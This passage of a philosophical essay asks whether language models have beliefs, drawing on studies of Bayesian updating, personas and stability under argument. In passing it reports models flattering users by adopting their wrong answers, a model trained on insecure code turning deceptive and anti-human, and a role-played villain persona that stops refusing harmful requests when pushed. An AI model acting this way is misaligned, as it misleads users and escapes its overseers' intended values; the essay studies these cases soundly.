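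That last figure understates how self-aware the models were. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, the attribute it picks out favours the option the model rejected, so it is almost certain to differ from the model's stated reason. If nearly all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was about 0.610 / 0.804, or 76 per cent. Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the leading attributes were nearly tied. When Freedman and Toni compared the stated reason with the attribute that best explained the model's actual choice, the two differed 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the leading attributes were closest, but only 11 per cent of the time where one attribute was furthest ahead.

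Some real mismatches remain. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the formula picked out a different attribute from the one named in the model's explanation, and removed one of the two from the description of both options. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of cases, while removing the explanation's attribute changed it in 36 per cent. The models' explanations were therefore informative, but their past choices were a better guide to what affected their decisions.

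Freedman and Toni take their idea of superficial belief from Schwitzgebel and conclude that models have only a weak form of it, limited to particular decisions. The weights may not represent beliefs, however. A large weight on safety might mean that the model believes safety helps patients most over five years, or that it prefers safe drugs regardless of their results. One could test this by telling the model that safety makes little difference to the five-year outcome and seeing whether the weight falls.

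### Responding to new evidence

A believer should also change its mind for good reasons. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for how much evidence should change a degree of belief. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from this rule when they take in evidence by different methods. With some methods, the models' changes were nearly Bayesian, while with others the models seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often led to better results on the task.

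This can happen when a model's assumptions about the strength of the evidence are wrong. For example, a model might give a patient a 10 per cent chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. It might also assume that a symptom is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, when it is only three times as common. Exact calculation from these assumptions raises the odds to 9 to 9, or 50 per cent, when the right answer is 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A rough rule that raises the estimate to 30 per cent violates Bayes' theorem but gives a much more accurate answer.

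More capable models generally do better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models that had been through only the first stage of training, the larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models violated the theorem when they had to answer without reasoning first, but reasoning closed most of the gap and kept them consistent over ten pieces of evidence. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all asked for reasoning before the answer, which may help explain why their results were better than Pal and colleagues'.

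A model's beliefs can guide its decisions even when they break the rules of probability. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 20 per cent. It also gives a 50 per cent chance that he smokes, and puts his risk at 40 per cent if he does and 20 per cent if he doesn't. Those figures imply an overall risk of 30 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found many inconsistencies like this, even in models whose decisions followed their stated probabilities fairly closely. An interpretationist can allow for them, as she does with people, so long as ascribing beliefs still predicts what the model does.

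### What success would mean on each account

Smolin and Wilder's method comes close to applying Dennett's test, since they use one number to summarise 16 answers and predict others they held back. But it covers only a small part of the behaviour he would want to predict, because the prompt usually supplies the goal and leaves the model two options.

A dispositionalist would treat the answers as a sample from a profile. If *z* is 0.3, the relevant profile is that of someone who thinks there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the patient has kidney disease, not someone who believes that the patient has it. Such a person would give that figure, turn down an even bet that the patient has the disease, and still recommend a test if missing it would be very harmful. The best models match this part of the profile well, which is good evidence that they come close to belief\* about these cases. These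 tests provide no evidence about the experiences that Schwitzgebel also requires for full belief.

None of these experiments depends on architecture either. Block's lookup table would get the same score as a model if it contained that model's answers. A representationalist can therefore accept all of Smolin and Wilder's results and still deny that the models have beliefs until someone finds suitable representations inside them. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

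### What single decisions leave out

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, each prompt contained all the information the model needed about the case. The model never had to look for more information, or remember or defend an earlier conclusion. They note that they have not yet shown that their method works on tasks with more than one step.

Pal and colleagues tried two such tasks with their older models. In one, a model could answer a trivia question itself or use a search tool that was guaranteed to find the right answer. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. If stated confidence reflected belief, models should have searched more often and changed their answers more readily when they were less confident. Most did, but the relation was only moderate, and for some models confidence was almost unrelated to whether they searched.

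Longer tasks expose further problems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes repeated games in which models' updates to their beliefs about the game departed further from Bayes' theorem as the rounds went on. Llama 3.1 70B at first adjusted its internal estimates by about the right amount, but later adjusted them too little. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind the evidence, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the outcome. All seven were fairly small by current standards, so the strongest models might do better.

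A model may also fail to keep to a choice it has made. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses a target and answers yes or no to a player's questions. The target tended to shift from one turn to the next. A single question would not reveal this, because one yes or no is compatible with many targets. If a person chooses an otter as the target, she continues to believe she chose it, and we rely on that belief to predict her later answers.

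Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts didn't require such persistence, because each one presented the case afresh. The agreement between the answers shows that a capable model tends to reach similar conclusions when given the same facts, but not that any one instance would keep its conclusion through a long conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had instances reason separately about the same case, the instances often gave different probabilities.

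## Whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the persona

When two instances of the same model give different probabilities for the same patient, it is unclear what the model believes. This problem hardly arises with people, because each person has one body, one memory and usually one character. A language model has one set of weights, thousands of separate conversations, and characters that can appear in many of them. Dispositional profiles and patterns in behaviour both have to belong to something, so both accounts need to say whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the character.

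### Weights, instances and threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. He often hears from people who think a new AI character with its own beliefs and projects has emerged from their conversations. He calls this character "Aura".

Chalmers speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid deciding whether such things really have beliefs. A system quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Quasi-belief is much easier to have than belief\*, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout. But quasi-beliefs need an owner just as beliefs do, so his arguments apply to both.

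In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his three reasons for thinking that the model itself is not the believer. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it.

One can answer the first objection by talking about the model as it runs on a company's computers. The second is weaker than it seems, because a person's belief that Paris is in France doesn't change during a conversation either. It shows only that the weights can't acquire a new belief from a user, such as where Henry left his keys. The third is the most serious for dispositionalists and interpretationists, and it doesn't depend on what is inside the model.

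The owner isn't a particular computer either. A company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each computer handles many other conversations. An instance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the computing happens. (Chalmers calls it a virtual instance.)

But some services also switch models partway through a conversation, for example by sending a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. One instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversation as its context, according to his definition as quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025). Chalmers compares threads to the characters in the television series *Severance*, whose work and home selves share a body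 but not memories.

Congdon objects that one could switch models at every token and probably still get coherent text. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts only one token. But a believer can't last only one token, because most of the dispositions that make up a belief take many tokens to show. Someone who treated every token as coming from a new believer would also have no reason to expect the next sentence to agree with the last.

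### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers pays too little attention to personas, which they define as stable dispositional profiles that we can recognise again and interpret as characters with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant that most users meet is one persona. Another appeared when researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to give anti-human and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, as if it had become a generally villainous character.

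Aura may be a third. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and found that the models' activations varied most with how closely the role resembled the usual assistant. As a long conversation led one model to say it was conscious, its activations moved away from those typical of the assistant. The researchers could stop the Aura-like behaviour by pushing the activations back.

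Beckmann and Butlin use these findings to propose two new candidates for the believer. One is the part of an instance in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. The other is the persona wherever it appears, or more exactly the mechanisms in the running model that produce it. Suppose a user becomes attached to Aura, loses her account, and then prompts the same model back into the same character. It is natural to say she has partly recovered the Aura she knew. They consider both proposals serious rivals to the view that the believer is the instance.

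They also give a good argument against dividing an instance by persona. After an iron rod went through his brain in 1848, the railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and rude, but he remained the same person and kept his memories. Similarly, an instance that takes on the persona Aura still has access to the earlier conversation. If the user said earlier that Henry's keys were in the refrigerator, Aura can presumably still tell her where they are. If Aura were a new believer, we would have to say that it came into existence already believing this because of what the user had told its predecessor.

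Treating a persona as one believer across conversations is a problem if two users tell Aura incompatible things, because Aura would then believe a claim in one conversation and its opposite in another. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind gives up the old belief, and we then use the new one to predict what she does. To predict what Aura will say, we always have to know which conversation it is in, so it is simpler to ascribe such beliefs to the instance.

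### Choosing by behaviour alone

A dispositionalist can partly answer this question without looking inside the model. The weights are disposed to answer that the keys are in the refrigerator if a user says so, and that they are in a coat pocket if a user says that instead. Similarly, Joe would believe that the beer was gone if his roommate told him so, but he doesn't believe it yet, because a disposition to acquire a belief is not the belief itself. So the weights have, at most, the beliefs that nearly every instance shows regardless of what its user has said, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

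A real-patterns theorist can ask which way of dividing the system into believers gives the best predictions for the least description. Beckmann and Butlin attribute a similar rule to Goldstein and Lederman, who look for things whose behaviour we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing them too finely. Suppose a thousand instances share 500 beliefs from training and each has picked up five more from its own conversation. Describing every instance separately takes 1,000 × 505 = 505,000 ascriptions. Stating the shared beliefs once, then each instance's own five, takes 500 + 5,000 = 5,500.

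This doesn't show that the weights are also a believer. A teacher can say that everyone in the class knows that 7 × 8 is 56 without supposing that the class itself also knows it. The common list may likewise be a generalisation about many believers, which are alike because they have the same weights. One reason to prefer this reading is that what a user tells one instance doesn't affect what the others do.

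Still, a real-patterns theorist may have to accept more than one kind of believer. Dennett thought two different interpretations of Ella could both describe real patterns, and different ways of dividing up a model's behaviour might too. The best way to divide it may also vary with the prompt. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Self*, found that telling an AI to identify with something smaller or larger, such as a persona or a whole family of models, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

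Not every character that a model plays has to count as a believer. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Ascribing beliefs to the Queen helps to predict the game, but Keeling and Street count only two minds at the table, because describing what the two players think is simpler and more reliable. By contrast, they think a chatbot's character is a real pattern that the user and the model sustain in the conversation by anticipating each other, and that it can have beliefs of its own.

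The better description seems to depend on the character. Congdon points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as someone tells it to play a villain, and he thinks this makes the quasi-beliefs much less useful. But Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that an assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refuses harmful requests. We can predict the refusal from what the assistant wants, not from what Voldemort wants, so this Voldemort is like Roberta's Queen. When researchers pushed a model more deeply into the role, it did not refuse. The assistant's values no longer predict the behaviour in that case, and Voldemort is a better candidate for the believer.

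### What the inside adds

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner people seem to meet in a conversation is an illusion. Ten exchanges in the same conversation may run in ten data centres, and he holds that only the transcript connects them in any way that matters. Keeling and Street reply that the character was never inside any of the models, so it can survive a move between them.

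Beckmann and Butlin reply that as a model processes each token, it stores numbers that it uses again when it produces later tokens. To choose the 101st token, Llama 3 70B uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate streams of these numbers. If the conversation moves to another computer running the same model, that computer usually rebuilds the numbers almost exactly from the transcript.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer instances to threads because a different model can't use the stored numbers and has to compute its own. In their example, Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that activations representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the second line. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it might have ended the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude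 that such a conversation probably contains two minds, at least if representationalism is true.

A dispositionalist can find out what has changed without the stored numbers, by having each model finish the line many times and comparing the endings. She would probably find that the plan to write "rabbit" was gone but that any belief the user had stated outright, such as where the keys are, had survived. If the two models had the same dispositions, the switch would not change what the system believed. Her account gives her no reason to insist on a yes-or-no answer about whether the same believer is still there.

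Beckmann and Butlin's experiments raise a similar question about whether a persona persists when the model isn't writing. While one model was reading the user's messages, its activations were nearly the same whether it had been replying as Aura or as the assistant. They suggest that the persona remains because the model is ready to return to it. This dispositional answer is a good one, since people also keep their beliefs while they listen.

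In a second experiment, they left the transcript of an Aura conversation unchanged but altered some of the numbers that the model had stored for its own earlier replies. They then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a "language model" every time with it. So an instance's weights and text don't fully determine its dispositions if someone interferes with what it has stored. But the difference showed up in its answers, where a dispositionalist would look for it, so they could tell that the persona had changed without looking inside the model, although looking inside explained why.

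### Five openings for each case

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment predicted a model's decisions from a single degree of belief. They also compared weights with instances, using only the models' outputs. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, the model wrote five separate openings in which it reasoned about how likely the claim was, without having to give a number. Smolin and Wilder then asked for a probability five times after each opening, which produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

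The opening typically explained about half the variance in the answers about a given case. If only the weights and the facts of the case mattered, answers that followed the same opening would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones. For example, suppose the model answers 20 or 30 per cent equally often after one opening, and 30 or 40 per cent equally often after another. The averages for the two openings are 25 and 35, each five points from the overall average of 30, so the variance between openings is 5² = 25. Each answer is also five points from the average for its own opening, which adds another 25. The opening therefore explains 25 out of 50, or half.

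That proportion doesn't measure how far apart the answers were, and would be the same if they had ranged only from 29 to 31 per cent. A second test shows more directly whether the differences matter for prediction. Smolin and Wilder had the models write 20 openings per case and answer all 16 prompts after each one. They then repeated their main experiment's predictions, using answers that followed either the same opening or a different one. Answers from a different opening were still informative, but those from the same opening generally gave better predictions, sometimes much better.

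These results support ascribing beliefs to instances, though instances of the same model tend to hold similar beliefs. Neither model was the strongest in the study, so instances of more capable models might differ less. The experiment also didn't compare personas, but the same method could test whether answers from one conversation better predict answers in another when the same persona is active in both.

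Whether a model counts as inconsistent can depend on what we take the believer to be. Suppose that two instances read the same patient's profile, and one estimates the risk of kidney disease at 20 per cent while the other estimates it at 40 per cent. If their instructions are to screen at 33.3 per cent or more, the first advises against screening and the second recommends it. Each instance's advice fits its own estimate. But if we ascribe both answers to the weights, a single believer both would and would not screen the same patient.

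The same distinction applies to Schwitzgebel's examples. Claude gave two answers about manganese within one reply, so that instance was inconsistent. If ChatGPT's different rankings of waffles and eggs came from separate conversations, they show only that its weights don't determine a single ranking, and each instance may have had a consistent preference.

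## Systems whose dispositions are unstable

Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will normally still say so next week, however we word the question. One of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* is that the dispositions stay fairly stable unless new evidence turns up. In March 2025 he thought language models generally failed to meet his conditions, because they forgot their earlier commitments and users could easily get them to make a statement and then take it back. He quoted a reply in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself about manganese, though the model answered the same question correctly on other occasions.

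He also pointed out that it is hard to tell where a model's beliefs\* end and its "wobbly responding" begins, and this remains hard with newer models. Answers can wobble for several reasons, some of which matter much more to belief than others.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

Suppose a model usually says that the capital of Australia is Canberra but sometimes says Sydney. This may be due to the random way in which programs pick tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that allows for such variation. On their view, a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if it would do it in a suitable proportion of cases. A glass can be fragile even if it would survive some falls, and a model can be disposed to say "Canberra" even if it occasionally doesn't.

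One objection to the proposal is that there are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, so it is hard to define a proportion of them. With a model we can at least list prompts and count, though somebody still has to choose the list. What the instance does after the slip also matters. If it goes on to recommend a hotel in Canberra to someone visiting the Australian parliament, "Sydney" was like a slip of the tongue. If it recommends a hotel in Sydney, it has begun to show other dispositions that fit the wrong answer.

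The answer may also depend on wording. A model that said "Canberra" when asked for the capital, but "Sydney" when asked where the parliament sits, would have a tendency tied to one phrase and only a small part of the belief's dispositional profile. Wording can also mislead researchers. Earlier work had reported that even capable models often fail to acknowledge that a user believes something false. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that this weakness was much smaller or absent with some phrasings. But not every effect of wording is a defect, since "Is it really Canberra?" suggests that the asker has some reason for doubt.

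A model may also change its answer because a user objects, or because it has learned something. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates these cases by giving models either a bare challenge, in which the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", or a reference note containing real evidence. In another condition, the user offers the same evidence as her own opinion, because good evidence should count whoever supplies it. A model that says "Sydney" after a bare challenge has given way to pressure, but one that says it after reading a convincing report that the government has moved there has responded as a believer should. Ignoring the report would be evidence that the model lacked the belief, because believers are disposed to change their minds for good reasons.

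### Masked and vanishing dispositions

Something can have a disposition that doesn't show. A glass wrapped in packing material won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks its fragility.

A disposition can also vanish when someone tests it. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and makes it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. Handfield and Bird give a more ordinary example in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2007). A fire would burn the house down if it got too hot, but the heat would set off a sprinkler and put the fire out. Philosophers call such an arrangement a fink. Finks can also create a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tested the wire would find a current,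 though it was dead until the test began.

Language models seem to provide examples of all three. If a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, the game masks its tendency to say that the Earth is round, and the tendency shows again when the game ends. Asking "Are you sure?" may work like the sprinkler, because a challenge meant to test how firmly a model holds a view may remove the view. A question may work like the device on the wire if the model forms an opinion only while answering. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's opening remarks about a case shaped the probabilities it then gave, which is some evidence for this.

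Handfield and Bird give a reason not to treat a model's deference to users as another mask, one that hides its belief that Canberra is the capital. In their example, Joon can't digest the lactose in milk, so he sometimes adds the missing enzyme to his drink. He is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme masks the intolerance. Jim's body makes the enzyme itself, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant with a built-in mask. Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing lacks a disposition if the interfering factor is a lasting part of that thing. So if training has left a model with a lasting tendency to agree with anyone who contradicts it, the model is not disposed to stand by its answer that Canberra is the capital.

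Other philosophers think that lasting internal masks are possible. Michael Fara defends only temporary ones, which Handfield and Bird are willing to grant. For example, someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons may keep that disposition while a glass of milk briefly protects her.

Whether a factor is internal depends on what we take the believer to be. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium that is disposed to melt down, next to a fail-safe mechanism that would stop it. The uranium and the mechanism together are not disposed to melt down. Similarly, an instruction to be friendly and agreeable is external to a model's weights but internal to an instance, which includes the text of the conversation. The instruction could still mask one of the instance's dispositions if a later message would cancel the instruction. Deference that comes from the weights is internal to both the weights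 and the instance, and later messages do not change the weights.

### Arguing models out of 2 + 2 = 4

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for claims that models would not give up under any pressure. They think people have such beliefs, like Wittgenstein's "I have hands", and would sooner reject a clever argument than abandon one. For models, they chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landing was real, and that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain.

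They tested eight models available by October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and in February 2026 eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation could last 20 turns, and they ran five for each model and claim. The researchers used four kinds of pressure:

- They appealed to trust, asking the model to prove its friendship by agreeing.
- They argued that the model knew nothing, because it had only its training data and no independent way to check it.
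- They used the model's small concessions to demand larger ones.
- They described how the model was arguing, for instance by accusing it of conceding a point and then finding a graceful way out.

All eight older models gave way to appeals to trust alone. The leading newer models rejected these appeals, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one conversation rather than agree. The researchers needed philosophical arguments to move the newer models. A model would admit that it couldn't verify its training without relying on that training, and the researchers would reply that it therefore had no right to reject any particular claim, including 2 + 2 = 5. Some models held out until the researchers turned to how those models were arguing. Every model eventually gave way in at least one case.

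An earlier supplement by Sokol and colleagues seems to contradict this. It reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held out on all five claims, and that GPT-5.2 never gave way in its 65 turns (13 per claim). The difference probably comes from the test rather than the models, since the later conversations were longer and included arguments the researchers tried only after the others had failed.

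The result is also weaker than it sounds because of how the researchers counted failures. A model failed on a claim if it gave way in any of the five runs. Suppose a model gives way in one conversation in ten, independently each time. The chance that it fails on a given claim is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and the chance that it gives way at least once across all 25 conversations, and so is counted among the models that gave way, is 93 per cent. The actual runs were probably less independent, because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token every time. Sokol and colleagues say clearly that their criterion shows only that a failure can happen, not how often it does.

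They also counted suspending judgment as giving way. In one test from the supplement, they told GPT-5.2 to be friendly and argued with it at length about the Moon landing. It ended up saying that it had no justified degree of confidence, and that if forced to give a number it would say 50 per cent "to represent withholding". Many philosophy students have said something similar after reading Descartes, and David Hume found that his own sceptical doubts looked ridiculous after dinner and a game of backgammon. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of this kind, so we can't tell how many of the newer models ever asserted that 2 + 2 = 5.

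A dispositionalist cares more about what else changed. If a model suspends judgment about 2 + 2 but still adds up a restaurant bill correctly, it has kept most of the profile. The researchers didn't test this systematically. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o said that ships fade into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon. An earlier version of the paper treated this as a sign that the change had spread to related claims, as a change of belief would. The later version accepts that the model may only have been reasoning from a supposition.

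Some changes didn't last. Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution was false, but when the user demanded that it say so again without caveats, it refused and said it had been trying to go along with the user's framework. According to the later paper, runs stopped as soon as a model gave way, which would hide any recovery like this one.

Sokol and colleagues show that models will abandon even very basic claims when given certain arguments, and conclude that models lack a key component of human cognition. Their finding is good evidence that the models lack unshakable beliefs, but most beliefs aren't unshakable. A woman who believes that her friend lives in Germany will drop the belief as soon as someone tells her he has moved, but she did believe it until then.

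### Giving way as a kind of learning

A model that adopts a user's mistake may be seeking approval, or it may be treating what the user says as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a statement supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the statement.

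The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But they followed a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. The higher the accuracy the prompt attributed to a source, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's.

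The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If the models were deferring only for the user's benefit, they should have deferred less when only the grader would see the answer, but the difference was small. This suggests that giving way often changes what the instance would tell anyone, so it loses its earlier disposition rather than just hiding it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a habit that began as a way of pleasing people can continue when those people won't see the result.

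Holding firm was a poor measure of good judgment. In another test, half the questions were ones that the models had got wrong and the added statement answered correctly. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27 per cent for Opus 5 and 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looked more stable, but its response depended less on whether the suggestion was well supported, since its rate rose by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

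Schwitzgebel's stability condition makes an exception for new evidence, so a fair test has to measure both resistance to pressure and openness to evidence. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a related standard. Some models generally defer often and others rarely, but no model should defer more often on its high-confidence answers than on its low-confidence ones.

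A model's views can also shift when nobody is pressing it to change them. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, examined whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a conversation gets longer. Most earlier tests used questions with one right answer, so a model might look inconsistent only because it couldn't solve the problem. The researchers instead wrote multiple-choice questions on which any choice was correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased their logical failures, so a model can keep its view steady while reasoning badly.

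*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by contrast, reports that larger models' answers about what they believe passed more consistency checks. The two findings are compatible, because the benchmark compares answers to related questions, whereas Tsujimura and colleagues looked at what happens as one text gets longer. Perhaps size helps a model more to recognise the same fact in different questions than to keep to a choice.

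### Two hundred conversations

A real-patterns theorist can ask which description of an unstable model is shortest. Suppose researchers hold 200 conversations with a model about some claim P. In 100 of them the user expresses no opinion, and the model asserts P 95 times. In the other 100 the user objects, and the model asserts P only 10 times. A verbatim record of whether the model asserted P takes 200 bits, one for each conversation. The table shows how many bits the same record takes with the most efficient code based on each of four descriptions of the model.

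| Description | Neutral conversations | Conversations with pushback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asserts P 52.5% of the time | 93.7 | 106.0 | 200 |
| It asserts P 95% of the time | 28.6 | 389.7 | 418 |
| It agrees with the user 90% of the time, and otherwise could say anything | 100.0 | 46.9 | 147 |
| It asserts P 95% of the time, but only 10% if the user objects | 28.6 | 46.9 | 76 |

The overall rate of 52.5 per cent is accurate, but encoding the results with it takes as many bits as copying them out. Saying that the model believes P and occasionally slips requires many more bits, because it treats every denial of P as a rare event that takes 4.3 bits to record, and the conversations with pushback contain 90 denials.

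"It agrees with the user" does better than either. Its advantage grows if the model behaves the same way about a thousand other claims, because the rule has to be stated only once. But the rule alone can't predict what the model says in neutral conversations, where the user has given no opinion. Adding that the model otherwise asserts P saves another 71 bits, far more than the roughly seven needed to state a rate to the nearest per cent. The best description therefore includes both the model's tendency to assert P and its tendency to agree with the user.

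Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that "agrees with the user" would itself be too crude a rule for predicting their models' answers. A rule that also included how credible each source seemed would predict more of those answers.

This comparison also helps with a problem that Handfield and Bird raise for anyone who allows a thing to have opposite dispositions. If a model is disposed both to assert P and to deny it, Handfield and Bird would want a principled reason for saying that one disposition is the one that matters. A real-patterns theorist doesn't have to choose, because they can use each disposition to predict what happens in different circumstances.

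### Four ways to describe the model

It would be wrong to say that the invented model has no belief about P at all, because that description throws away the 71 bits we save by mentioning P. The description would be right if the model's answers followed no usable pattern, or if they depended on the exact words of the question.

Schwitzgebel could call the model an in-between believer. That is accurate, but it is only useful if we say which dispositions the model lacks. One person might assert P readily but be unable to defend it, while another defends P in argument but never acts on it. Both are in-between believers, but we would predict quite different things about them.

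A third possibility is that the model's belief depends on the context. If the believer is the instance, this means that each instance believes P until the user objects, and then changes its mind for a bad reason. Gullible people often do this, and we don't say that they never believed anything. The description is right if the rest of the instance's behaviour changes too. Suppose a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the instance agrees, and she then asks it to plan a visit to the national parliament. If it books her a hotel in Sydney, it has changed its mind. But if we had to ascribe a new belief for every change of wording, we would only be listing the model's answers and calling them beliefs.

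Finally, the model may have a different attitude to what it says after the objection, such as supposing that P is false, playing along or being polite. GPT-5.2 drew this distinction when the user pressed it on the claim that the Earth is flat. It offered to accept the claim as a premise for the conversation but refused to affirm it as a fact.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, show how to test for such an attitude. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as various historical figures, using 300 answers written in character for each. They then inserted a false claim from the figure's time into the model's reply, such as that the luminiferous ether carries light, and responded "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by such claims only 14 per cent of the time and relied on them in answering related questions about 35 per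 cent of the time, so it was mostly playing a part. A more thorough kind of character training raised these figures to 62 and 70 per cent, which is much closer to how someone who believes in the ether would respond.

They also used a probe to check whether the models represented such claims as true. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the simpler training raised the score of the figures' false beliefs by 0.05, and the more thorough training raised it by 0.12. In models that training had made broadly malicious, false claims about historical evils rose by 0.28, but these models defended false claims only 56 per cent of the time. Someone who trusted the probe would say that the malicious models believed their claims much more strongly than the thoroughly trained characters did. A dispositionalist would say that the two were about equally committed.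 The comparison is rough, because the two groups defended different claims, but it shows that the choice of theory can affect how we classify real systems.

The 200 answers from the invented model aren't enough to distinguish a change of mind from a different attitude. We would need to know what the instance does next, for example whether it returns to P when the user says she was only testing it, and whether it relies on P in a task she hasn't connected with the argument.

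### Are people any steadier?

Schwitzgebel warns against requiring too much consistency, because people are far from consistent. Many are more willing to have an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. People also give way to social pressure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was the same length as another. In twelve of the rounds, a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer first. Participants followed the actors in about a third of these rounds, but about three-quarters of them did so at least once, so most failed the any-run criterion.

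Sokol and colleagues did not test their arguments on people, so their claim that people would resist them relies on theories of human belief rather than a comparison. The claim is probably true for 2 + 2 = 4, since few adults would say the answer is 5 because a stranger asked them to show trust, as some of the older models did. It is less clear that people would resist 20 turns of skilled philosophical argument better than the newer models, if saying "I suppose I can't be certain either way" counted as giving way.

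A fair comparison would also have to account for researchers' ability to restart a conversation with a model as often as they like. They can find out which argument works and use it on an instance that has no memory of the earlier attempts. People remember, and most would become suspicious or leave after the second attempt. On the other hand, someone who gives in to Asch's actors usually goes back to judging lengths correctly as soon as she is alone, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that models deferred about as much when the user couldn't see their answers.

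Even an exact comparison between people and models wouldn't settle whether models have beliefs. If people did as badly as the models, failing the test wouldn't show that a system lacks beliefs, since people plainly have them. If people did much better, the models would lack part of the dispositional profile that people have, and we would still have to ask how much of the rest they share.
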